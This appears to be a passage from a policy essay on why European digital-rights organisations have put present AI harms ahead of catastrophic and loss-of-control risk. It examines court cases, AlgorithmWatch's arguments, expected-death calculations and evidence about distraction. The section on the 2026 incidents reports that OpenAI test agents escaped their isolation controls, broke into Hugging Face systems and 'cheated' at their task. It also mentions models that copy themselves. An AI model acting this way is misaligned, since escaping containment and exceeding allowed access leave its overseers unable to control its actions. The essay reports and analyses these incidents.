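However, the law covers more than harm that has already happened to someone. Courts have ruled on dangers that were secret, uncertain, decades away or shared by a whole population.

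Roman Zakharov, a Russian editor, could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone, but the European Court of Human Rights let him sue anyway and ruled in his favor in *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Russian law allowed the security services to intercept any mobile call without ever telling the user, and people who suspected a tap had no effective way to challenge it in Russia. To show that nobody checked whether taps were necessary, Zakharov submitted a note in which one district court said it never refused a request.

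The judges held that to count as a victim, such a person must show that the surveillance law could affect him, either because it targets a group he belongs to or because it covers all users. He must also show that something about his own situation puts him at risk, but only if his country offers an effective remedy.

An applicant would struggle to use this exception in a case about catastrophic AI risk. The judges created it to stop governments from escaping review by keeping their powers secret, and they reasoned that the threat of surveillance already restricts people who use a phone. The secrets AI companies keep about their models do not conceal a state power, and the possibility that a model will escape in the future does not restrict anyone's freedom now. The ruling would be much more useful against a government that used AI to read everyone's messages.

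The right to life fits catastrophic risk better. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the landslide buried slum houses below it. Thirty-nine people died, nine of them relatives of a resident named Öneryıldız. An expert report had warned of a methane explosion almost two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. A state has to regulate dangerous activities, from licensing to supervision, and officials have to act when they know or ought to know of a "real and immediate risk". The government had argued that the danger was not immediate, but the court replied that it had existed since long before the report and could only have grown while the tip kept operating unchanged.

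This would be a strong precedent after an AI accident. If a regulator ignored a report that an AI agent might shut down a regional power grid, and hospital patients died when it did, their families could argue much as Öneryıldız did. The court's list of dangerous activities already includes a reservoir, nuclear tests and a weapons-disposal plant, so adding a badly supervised power grid would not extend it much.

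A claim about loss of control is harder to make, because the judges have since explained that a threat must be close in place as well as in time. People beside a rubbish tip are in more danger than people across town, but nobody lives closer than anyone else to a model that is spreading through computer networks. Proving that officials knew of the risk is becoming easier, however, because governments now test frontier models and commission reports about them. EU governments could also reply that they have regulated frontier AI through the AI Act. That defence might fail, because Turkey had safety rules too and its officials ignored them, but the applicant would need to find a similar failure to enforce the Act.

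The German Kalkar case concerned a much larger potential disaster. In 1972 the authorities licensed a fast-breeder reactor, then a new type of nuclear plant, and the owner of a nearby farm challenged the decision. Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I* summarizes German law as allowing such a license only if the operator took "every necessary precaution" in the light of existing science and technology. The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1978. The judges held that when the possible damage is this severe, even a small probability of it triggers the state's duty to protect its citizens. But they did not demand absolute safety, and said the public had to accept the uncertainty that remained once a disaster was practically ruled out. They added that lawmakers might have to reconsider their policy if unexpected developments called it into question.

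Kalkar is the strongest counterexample to the idea that law cannot handle an uncertain probability. Its standard would suit frontier AI fairly well, because evidence of a dangerous ability would call for precautions and new evidence would call for a reassessment. But the farm owner was able to challenge a license, and Germany does not license the training of AI models. A German worried about AI would instead have to argue that lawmakers had done too little to protect people, and the Constitutional Court usually gives lawmakers wide discretion over how to do that.

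Climate cases come closest to AI in that everyone is exposed and the worst harm lies in the future. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The environmental foundation Urgenda could sue because Dutch law lets organizations go to court for the public interest. The judges relied on the Convention's rights to life and private life. They took an "immediate" risk to mean one that directly threatens the people concerned, even if it takes decades to materialize. They also did not accept the Netherlands' tiny share of world emissions as an excuse.

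A Dutch rights organization could probably get an AI case in front of a judge this way, but winning it would be harder. The 25% cut that the judges ordered in *Urgenda* came from climate science, and governments had repeatedly accepted it as the minimum for developed countries. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent for AI, such as a maximum chance of losing control of a model, or on a way to measure that chance. The UN human rights chief demanded an agreement on red lines in September 2026, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). Such an agreement would give judges a standard to enforce.

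*KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) went further on who may sue. An association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, and four of its members sued Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges agreed that older women are especially vulnerable to climate change but rejected the four women's claims because none had proved unusually severe effects on herself. They allowed the association to sue, and it won. To qualify, an association must be lawfully established, exist to defend the people affected and be genuinely representative of them, but it does not have to show that any member would count as a victim.

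A rights organization could meet most of those conditions, perhaps after amending its statutes, but the court confirmed in 2025 that they apply only to climate cases. In that ruling, on illegal dumping of toxic waste in southern Italy, it refused to let associations sue on behalf of residents. If the exception does not cover land that is already poisoned, judges are unlikely to extend it to an AI model that might escape. The court had also begun the Swiss case by accepting as fact that climate change is a serious threat, that states know this and can act, and that current efforts are not enough. An applicant in an AI case would have to prove the equivalent points about AI.

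### Does the right to life already require states to act?

Druzin and colleagues think human rights law covers catastrophic AI risk. They rely on the work of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a global treaty on civil and political rights. In a 2019 comment on the right to life, the committee wrote that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that they can violate the right even if nobody dies. Later, in a complaint against Australia, it considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. For environmental damage, the committee also endorsed the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the same reasoning covers any grave but uncertain threat to life, so states must regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

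The argument is stronger on foreseeable threats than on precaution. The committee's words about foreseeable threats are broad enough to include AI, but it endorsed precaution when discussing the environment. Druzin and colleagues extend that endorsement to AI by analogy, without a ruling to rely on. They also want developers to have to prove that their models are safe, but admit that this idea does not yet have enough international support. The duty they describe binds only states, and human rights law places no direct obligations on companies.

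The Council of Europe also advises, though more cautiously, that states may have to assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, even when the threat comes from a private company. In the same guidance, it cites an earlier ruling that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. A rights group could quote the ruling to any government that wants its country to lead in AI.

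The law can cover catastrophic risk, but nobody yet has a reliable way to win a case about it, so rights organizations still have good reason to hesitate. A badly chosen case could produce a narrow ruling on what counts as a "real and immediate" risk, and governments could then cite that ruling against people who sue over a polluting factory next to their homes.

### Legal limits or professional habit?

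Rights groups sometimes consider bringing a case they will probably lose when it concerns surveillance. In their 2024 advice on the AI Act, Iwańska and colleagues suggested exploring a challenge to its national-security exemption at the EU's highest court. Only a member state could bring the case, within two months of the law's publication, and no government had firmly opposed the exemption. They conceded that this "might be a lost battle" but still listed it as a high priority. Their recommendations on national security and transparency include litigation, while those on general-purpose models include only research and advocacy.

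European rights organizations also have experience of suing without a proven victim. Liberty, one of the groups that objected to the focus of the 2023 AI summit, had been an applicant in one of the surveillance cases that the *Zakharov* judges cited. Its lawyers already knew that a danger can matter in court before it has hurt an identifiable person.

Another habit, formed in surveillance cases, may matter more. In these cases, the government usually warns of a grave and uncertain threat, such as terrorism, and the rights lawyer demands evidence and a less intrusive solution. A lawyer who has done this for twenty years could easily hear a warning about rogue AI as the start of an argument for new state powers. The suspicion would have some basis, since some proposed safeguards, such as checking who rents large amounts of computing power, do raise privacy questions. This explanation is a guess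 about how lawyers think and would be hard to prove, but it would account for active resistance to the warnings, which a lack of standing alone would not.

Rights organizations can also work outside the courts. The Constitutional Court upheld the law behind the Kalkar reactor, but after years of protest and political dispute the government abandoned the finished plant before it ever operated. The 2021 coalition on the AI Act asked for a ban on emotion recognition without waiting for a plaintiff. It could have asked for safety tests of general-purpose models in the same way once ChatGPT had made those models a political issue.

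The AI Act then removed most of the obstacles that a loss-of-control complaint would face. *The EU AI Act*, an explainer by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes what the Act requires of companies that make models with systemic risk, wherever they are based. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can demand access to a model, impose fines and, in the worst case, force the model off the EU market. The Act's preamble lists loss of control and even self-copying models among the risks to consider, so Druzin and colleagues are too harsh when they write that the Act does not address the escape of AI from human control.

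None of these duties depends on a victim or on personal data. They also make the uncertain probability of a catastrophe much easier to deal with, because an outsider has to prove only that a company failed to assess the risk properly, not that a catastrophe is likely. In the case of the Californian model that copied itself, the organization in Brussels could ask what the company did after the test and whether it told the AI Office.

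The groups' formal role is weaker than the duties themselves. Iwańska and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, anyone can report a breach to a national authority, even if it doesn't affect them, which the GDPR does not allow. But the authority does not have to issue a decision, which is presumably why the coalition's scorecard treated complaints as a defeat. For frontier models, the AI Office enforces the rules instead of national authorities, and the Act gives an explicit right to complain to it only to companies that build on someone else's model. A rights organization can still write to the AI Office, or take evidence to the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can alert the Office to a dangerous model. Iwańska and colleagues recommended contact with the panel, but they also warned that some of the research needed for the Act would take technical skills that many groups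 did not have. For example, a lawyer who can find the flaws in a police database may not be able to judge whether a company's test for self-copying was any good.

If inherited legal tools were the main obstacle, the groups should have taken up frontier risk once the AI Act covered it and gave them a role. A few joined the negotiations on the Code of Practice, but mainly to press the rights issues they already worked on. It is still early to judge how they will use enforcement, since the Act gave the Commission the power to fine makers of general-purpose models only from August 2026. So far, their choices are as consistent with a deliberate decision to put present victims first as with professional habit, and less consistent with a legal barrier.

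## Do present victims come first as a matter of principle?

European rights organizations have principled reasons for putting present victims first, but they apply the principle loosely, and have campaigned for years against harms that had not happened yet. AlgorithmWatch has set out its reasons in detail. They are a strong objection to a calculation in which trillions of future people outweigh everyone alive today, but a much weaker one to a calculation that counts only people now living in the EU.

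### AlgorithmWatch's argument

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, begin by saying that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, including those from very powerful systems. They also agree that future people matter. They object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with general mental abilities like a person's, the sole focus of debate. They also object to the way longtermists and effective altruists rank risks. Their argument has roughly five steps:

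1. People who expect AGI treat it as inevitable, which leaves governments to decide only how to cope with it.
2. The probabilities they attach to a catastrophe are guesses that look like measurements.
3. Multiplying such a guess by a huge number of future people makes every present harm look negligible.
4. The result seems neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it leaves out dignity, justice and rights, which do not add up the way lives do.
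5. Governments and campaigners should therefore concentrate on accountability for the systems that companies are already building.

Loi and colleagues call the first mistake technological determinism. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in early 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Once a government believes this, they argue, it stops asking what kinds of AI people want and who should develop them. That is a good objection to Altman, but it does not fit people who want to prevent AGI. Loi and colleagues also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher, as an example of pessimistic determinism, but he called in 2023 for a shutdown of advanced AI development, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought AGI was inevitable.

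The second step concerns expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Loi and colleagues write that the theory ideally needs objective probabilities, such as those estimated from many coin tosses, while forecasts of AGI come from asking experts about something that has never happened. They are right about the forecasts, but their account of the theory is too narrow, because the statistician Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s how to build it on personal degrees of belief. Governments also rely on personal judgement when they prepare for possible wars.

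Loi and colleagues suspect that people who calculate in this way overlook slower dangers, though they concede that this suspected bias needs empirical research. Human rights violations might erode democracy, which might make countries less able to cooperate, which might leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one caused by an AI with the wrong goals. Unusually, the argument defends present victims by appealing to the survival of civilization. It is also speculative, because nobody has measured how likely any of the links is. A reader who rejects a 1% chance of AI catastrophe as a guess should be just as wary of this argument.

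The paper's conclusion is milder than its tone. In a footnote, Loi and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic "appropriately prioritize" testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loi and colleagues also want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". AlgorithmWatch therefore accepts that at least one route to catastrophe deserves attention now. But none of the examples they give of AlgorithmWatch's own work is about weapons or loss of control. The examples are methods for assessing effects on fundamental rights, studies of chatbots and elections, and investigations of data centers, working conditions and discrimination.

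### The calculation with and without future generations

Loi and colleagues illustrate the calculation they reject with a 1% chance of something that affects virtually infinite future generations.

Suppose that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A 1% chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 billion lives, about twelve times the number of people alive today. By that measure, the harm from an algorithm that wrongly cuts off benefits to 100,000 families is very small.

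Even without counting future generations or anyone outside the EU, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 4.5 million expected deaths among the EU's roughly 450 million people. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, and there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. Traffic accidents kill about 20,000 people a year in the EU and would take about 225 years to kill as many.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 10 trillion future people | Expected deaths among 450 million EU residents |
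|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 billion | 4.5 million |
| 0.1% | 10 billion | 450,000 |
| One in a million | 10 million | 450 |
| One in a billion | 10,000 | Less than one |

The longtermist version is hard to refute with evidence. Even if researchers showed that the chance of extinction was one in a million, the expected loss would still be 10 million lives. AlgorithmWatch is right to distrust a method that gives nearly the same advice whatever they find. In the version limited to EU residents, a one-in-a-million chance means 450 expected deaths, and a government could sensibly decide it had more urgent problems.

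In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This principle supports the second version and does not depend on longtermism. Engineers who design dams apply it without needing to count people not yet born.

The charge of determinism is weak against the second version, since a 1% chance of extinction leaves a 99% chance that it never happens. The charge of false precision becomes more important. When the sum includes 10 trillion future people, it barely matters whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%, but without them, the expected deaths fall from 4.5 million at 1% to 450,000 at 0.1%. The estimate could also be too low, though. An organization that ignores the risk is in effect assuming a probability close to zero, and if nobody can justify 1%, nobody can justify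 that figure either.

Another objection, which Loi and colleagues do not make, is that a campaigner cannot tell from the size of a risk how much she can reduce it. If a campaign cut a 1% risk by a thousandth, to 0.999%, it would save 4,500 lives in expectation. If it cut the risk by a millionth, it would save four or five. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A small organization in Warsaw could accept the calculation and still conclude that it would help more people by fighting a case about border surveillance. This seems to me the best practical defense of its choice, but it is a judgement about effectiveness, so it depends on who else is working on the problem and what the law allows.

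Some researchers on existential risk share AlgorithmWatch's dislike of the method. Their book chapter *Democratising Risk* criticizes an influential approach in their field for its apparent technological determinism and reliance on expected value. They want to separate the study of catastrophes from any particular view about why extinction would be bad. One can therefore reject longtermist arithmetic and still work on existential risk.

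### Can rights outweigh the numbers?

Both versions add up deaths, and Loi and colleagues object to that as well. They argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, at least if rights are what the American philosopher Robert Nozick called side-constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of it. For example, the police may not torture an innocent man, even to stop two other people from being tortured.

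This reply is strong when a safety measure would itself violate rights. Suppose a government could halve the risk of an AI catastrophe by reading everyone's private messages. A government that only counted expected deaths would probably do so, but if privacy is a side-constraint, it is not allowed to and has to reduce the risk some other way. Rights organizations would be well placed to make that argument. But Nozick left open whether side-constraints may be violated to avert a catastrophe.

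Side-constraints rule out certain actions, so they are much less helpful when an organization has to choose between two legitimate campaigns. A group that spends a year on tests for dangerous models fails to help people whom the police misidentify, just as it would if it worked on housing, but it does not violate their rights.

A rights organization could say instead that stopping a wrong comes before preventing a misfortune. If a ministry uses a biased algorithm to decide who gets benefits, it is wronging people and should stop at once. With a frontier model that someone else built, the ministry can only try to protect people. On many accounts of rights, the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to protect, so stopping the algorithm should come first. I find this more convincing than the appeal to side-constraints, but it covers only harms that the state itself causes. When a private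 company uses a biased recruitment tool, the state's duty is to protect people, as with a dangerous model.

One could also compare individuals one at a time instead of adding up deaths. Then nobody can say that 4.5 million expected deaths outweigh one woman's lost benefits. But each EU resident could still complain of facing a 1% chance of death, which most people would consider worse than a wrongly refused loan, though perhaps less serious than being deported to a war zone because of a false match. Comparing individuals keeps some present victims from being outweighed by numbers alone, but it does not justify ignoring the risk of catastrophe.

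### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present victims?

If talk of catastrophic risk took help away from present victims, rights organizations would have reason to resist such talk even if the risk is real. The Le Monde op-ed asserted this distraction argument in a single sentence.

Loi and colleagues offer a little evidence for it. They looked at jobs OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising in late August 2025 and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on misalignment and other speculative scenarios. This is some evidence of two American companies' priorities, but it does not show that either would have spent the money on discrimination if it had worried less about catastrophe.

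Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the argument more systematically. They reconstructed it from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation.
- Companies steer the public discussion towards future risks.
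- Politicians write laws about future AI.

The argument is that talk of existential risk has several effects that distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They found little support for the argument. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained this more simply than warnings about extinction did. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they have been in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. American politicians had not stopped dealing with present harms either. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

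Swoboda and colleagues still concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that useless. Swoboda and colleagues add that regulating current harms can also reduce future ones, in which case there is no need to choose between them.

Their assessment is careful, but most of their political examples are American, and examples from California are weak evidence about politics in Brussels. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That does not make the reasoning wrong, though a critic might have chosen different examples.

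The drafting of the Code of Practice is a better European example, and it gives the distraction argument some support. When the March 2025 draft made assessing discrimination risks optional, a rights campaigner could fairly complain that attention to catastrophic risks had pushed her issue aside. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for that change, and the drafters could have kept discrimination compulsory alongside weapons and loss of control. The groups' largest recent defeat, the delay to the high-risk rules, came from a drive to reduce the regulatory burden on companies and had little to do with fear of extinction.

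Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI's existential risks distract the public from its immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the results.

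Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed slightly more capable of causing them (up 0.18 on a 5-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in Britain | Their impact seemed lower (down 0.42 on a 10-point scale), just short of significance after correction for multiple tests |
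| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No significant change after the same correction |

In the first and third experiments, participants who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their worry about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and all the groups in the third experiment considered those harms more likely than existential ones. Only the drop in May 2024 fits the distraction argument, and the larger experiment a month later did not reproduce it.

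These experiments are good evidence against the claim that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. But they measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. They also provide very little evidence about funders and lawmakers, who must divide limited money and time between dangers, whereas a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten. Hoes was suitably cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

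Rights organizations might also choose present harms because they make better campaigns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for a foundation concerned with AI risk, found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more. Given these findings, even a campaigner who privately feared losing control of AI could decide to talk about jobs. That might explain silence about existential risk, but it would give her no reason to call the risk a distraction, as the Le Monde op-ed did.

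### Are the groups consistent?

European rights organizations also campaign to protect people who have not yet been harmed. Reclaim Your Face wanted an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance, which would protect people even in cities that had never installed a camera. In 2021 the coalition on the AI Act also asked for the power to ban new practices as technology developed.

The groups' concern for the climate is an even clearer exception. AlgorithmWatch investigates the spread of data centers, and Loi and colleagues criticize two longtermist writers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, for omitting environmental damage from an essay on the future of AI. Much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people who are not born yet, and AlgorithmWatch evidently cares about them, as it says it does.

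The groups could reply that surveillance and climate change differ from loss of control. Police forces already own cameras, and it is easy to see how an official might use them to follow a protester. The physics of climate change is also well established. This distinction is sensible, but it rests on a different principle from "present victims first", namely that a group should act against future harm when it understands how the harm would happen and has good evidence that it could.

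That principle fits the groups' actions much better. It would also explain why they ignored loss of control in 2023, when most of the evidence was theoretical or came from laboratories. It explains their lack of interest in biological weapons less well, because it is easy to understand how a model could help somebody make one. Loi and colleagues say that testing for this is justified, but they leave it to others.

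### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, an incident involving AI agents tested both principles. OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the dangerous actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by AI agents days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

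The agents may also have taken over a German programming site called DseWiki and posted more than 18,000 messages there, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database. The summary also mentions an EU investigation.

Experts disagreed about what the Hugging Face breach meant. Analysts cited in Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) thought the coordination among about 1,200 agents significantly increased the risk of AI escaping human control. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had not "gone rogue" and had simply cheated at the task it was given.

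I don't think Woodward's point is very reassuring, because an agent that cheats can do as much damage as one that rebels. But OpenAI stopped the agents once it noticed them, so this was a temporary failure of containment, not a full loss of control. The company took about a week after the break-in to find out what its models were doing.

The incidents gave groups that put present victims first little reason to change their priorities. They affected a company, Hugging Face, and a website, DseWiki, and nobody is known to have died or lost their home. A campaigner would still put a wrongful deportation first. Even 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says the incidents had not caused significant damage, though 80,000 Hours is a careers organization that ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem.

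They matter more for a group that waits for evidence of how a future harm could happen. Before July, a skeptic could say that models evaded their controls only in artificial experiments. The Hugging Face breach also began in a test, but it reached another company's servers. AlgorithmWatch's paper came out ten months earlier, so it could not have taken the breach into account. The breach weakens the suggestion that loss of control is merely a thought experiment, but it does not answer most of the paper's objections, which are about methods of calculation.

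On 18 September 2026, Bits of Freedom policy adviser Nadia Benaissa responded to the new warnings in *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026; "Now that the AI monster is turning on its maker"), writing that the hysteria was now complete. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that a researcher had just left Anthropic, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had then called for a slowdown, with support from Altman and Elon Musk.

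Benaissa's main argument is about whose deaths count. AI is already killing people, she writes, so what seems to shock people about the idea that it might kill us all is the word "all". She points to Palestinians killed by Israeli autonomous weapons in Gaza, and to thousands of targets in Iran that she says the United States bombed on instructions from Palantir's AI and Anthropic's Claude. She compares the AI companies' leaders to Frankenstein, who created the monster but sees a problem only when it might turn on him.

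She then turns to AI's demand for energy and drinking water, and to students who no longer learn to think because a chatbot writes their theses. She attacks the AI Act for excluding military use, and blames its delay partly on American lobbying.

This is a much better argument than the one sentence in Le Monde. Benaissa names the dead and identifies a real gap in the law. A government that worries about AI killing people in ten years but exempts the AI that is killing people now needs to justify that exemption. Her concern for present victims has also led her to frontier AI, since Claude is a frontier model.

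But the argument is no guide to how seriously we should take the extinction warnings. Someone can be appalled by the deaths in Gaza and also want to prevent a catastrophe in Europe. Benaissa doesn't say that the warnings are false. She mentions the Hugging Face breach as an example of AI acting on its own, but proposes nothing that would prevent another.

She also writes that we now depend mainly on developers to restrain themselves. That leaves out the AI Act's duties for makers of the most capable models, which the Commission could by then enforce with fines. It is less clear how well these duties cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the breach. Bits of Freedom could have asked the AI Office to clarify this.

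The article shows that a leading digital-rights group could know about a serious incident involving frontier AI and still respond to warnings of catastrophe mainly by pointing to present victims. However, one article by one policy adviser doesn't represent the position of the whole field.

Fight for the Future, an American digital-rights group that has long campaigned against AI in surveillance and war, reacted differently to the same news. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published four days before Benaissa's article, director Evan Greer said that nobody could trust the industry to regulate itself, but she thought people should believe the companies when they say their technology is dangerous. She called for strict regulation that would hold the companies accountable for harm they had already caused and prevent future harm. Greer shares most of Benaissa's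 commitments, so concern for present victims does not by itself require a group to set the warnings aside.

The Hugging Face breach also gave European rights lawyers plenty to work on. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, points out that the AI Act examines models one at a time, while the July breach came from many agents acting together. Liability law has a similar weakness because it is built around one actor, one action and one harm. If a thousand agents together caused a hospital to lose its patient records, the patients might find it very hard to establish whom to sue.

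## Did opposition to Big Tech make the warnings look like marketing?

European digital-rights groups had good reason to distrust the technology companies that warned about AI in 2023, and the companies' lobbying has since justified much of that distrust. But distrusting a company is usually a reason to regulate it. Distrust is therefore a better explanation for why some groups dismissed the warnings than for why so few asked for rules against catastrophic risk.

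### Why campaigners ask who benefits

In 2021, members of the European Parliament proposed banning online advertising based on tracking people. Facebook, which made nearly all its money from such advertising, argued that small businesses depended on it. Supporters of a ban, including EDRi and Amnesty International, had to argue that small businesses could advertise without tracking anyone.

Technology companies had also asked for regulation before. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for new internet rules in 2019, and in February 2020 the company brought proposals to Brussels. EU commissioner Thierry Breton dismissed them as too weak. A campaigner who remembered this would not have been very impressed when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked US senators to regulate AI in May 2023.

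The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) draws a rule from such experiences in *Der umgekehrte Zentaur* ("The reverse centaur"), a speech published in translation by the German digital-rights group Digitalcourage. He says people should ask who a device does something for and who it does it to. He also thinks that companies that already dominate their markets need exciting stories about AI to persuade investors that they can keep growing.

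Distrusting claims from those who profit from them is useful when, for example, a company that sells security cameras also supplies the crime figures. But a profit motive only explains why somebody might make a claim, not whether the claim is true. Vaccine manufacturers gain from warnings that measles is dangerous, and those warnings are accurate.

### The argument that fear sells

netzpolitik.org, a German news site that campaigns for digital rights, published *Die große Science-Fiction-Show* ("The great science-fiction show") in June 2023. The commentary contains the sentence "AI hype is the best marketing that tech companies could wish for", which Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* ("Confusing warning with advertising"), thinks still sums up the German debate. The site's own index of AI articles, *Schlagwort*, describes the hype as a staged deception meant mainly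 to make money. Another article listed there says that the myth of an all-powerful AI serves to promote commercial surveillance, prevent regulation and hide the exploitation of workers.

The idea is that a company that says its product could end civilization is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Some academics use the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but treats them as reasons for fear instead of hope. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, from a German art and design university, applies the term to the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

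Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, later contrasted the AI industry's strategy with the tobacco industry's in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a "radically new strategy", which is to draw attention to possible future threats instead of questioning the evidence of present harm. In Kayser-Bril's view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets the executives argue that only they can control what they have made.

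He adds that even the nuclear industry never tried this and always played down the danger of its reactors. But if no industry has ever advertised by saying that its product might kill everyone, AI executives may have found a new marketing tactic, or some of them may believe what they are saying.

### Do the facts support AlgorithmWatch's account?

Kayser-Bril argues that talk of existential risk diverted politicians from documented harms and helped companies escape regulation. He cites as evidence the pause letter, a speech by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and the later weakening of the AI Act.

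The signatories of the pause letter wanted AI laboratories to take a six-month break from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Kayser-Bril writes that executives including Elon Musk called for the pause, that none of them kept to it, and that "perhaps" they had another objective. This is a fair suspicion about Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organized the letter, and more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose companies would have had to stop, did not sign. The signatories also wanted governments to impose the pause if companies refused, and called for new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI. These demands make it unlikely that they were trying to show that the industry could be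 left to control itself.

In September 2023, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She was repeating a one-sentence statement from May. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, compiled it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Kayser-Bril says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement, but they were signatories. The more than 350 signatories also included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

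Kayser-Bril is right that von der Leyen went on to praise voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. He leaves out that in the same speech she urged lawmakers to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and wanted companies to follow its principles voluntarily until it applied. She presented voluntary rules as a stopgap, so the speech does not show that fear of extinction had replaced support for a binding law.

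The last step has the weakest support. Kayser-Bril writes that "a few months later" von der Leyen pushed for watering down much of the AI Act, but the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. The Act was weakened somewhat in late 2023, but national governments were behind much of that, for reasons that didn't require any belief about superintelligence. According to the netzpolitik.org coverage listed in *Schlagwort*, they wanted their police to have more freedom to use biometric surveillance and predictive policing, and they largely got their way against Parliament.

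Meanwhile, the law gained duties that the Commission's 2021 draft had not contained, including special ones for the makers of the most capable models. Talk of extinction did not spare those companies from regulation, if they had hoped it would.

Kayser-Bril also says that government documents from before 2023 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, citing the United States in 2016 as an example. The Obama White House's main report on AI from that year does mention the possibility of human extinction, though only to conclude that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. He is right that officials paid far more attention to the subject after 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this at least as well as a strategy by executives does.

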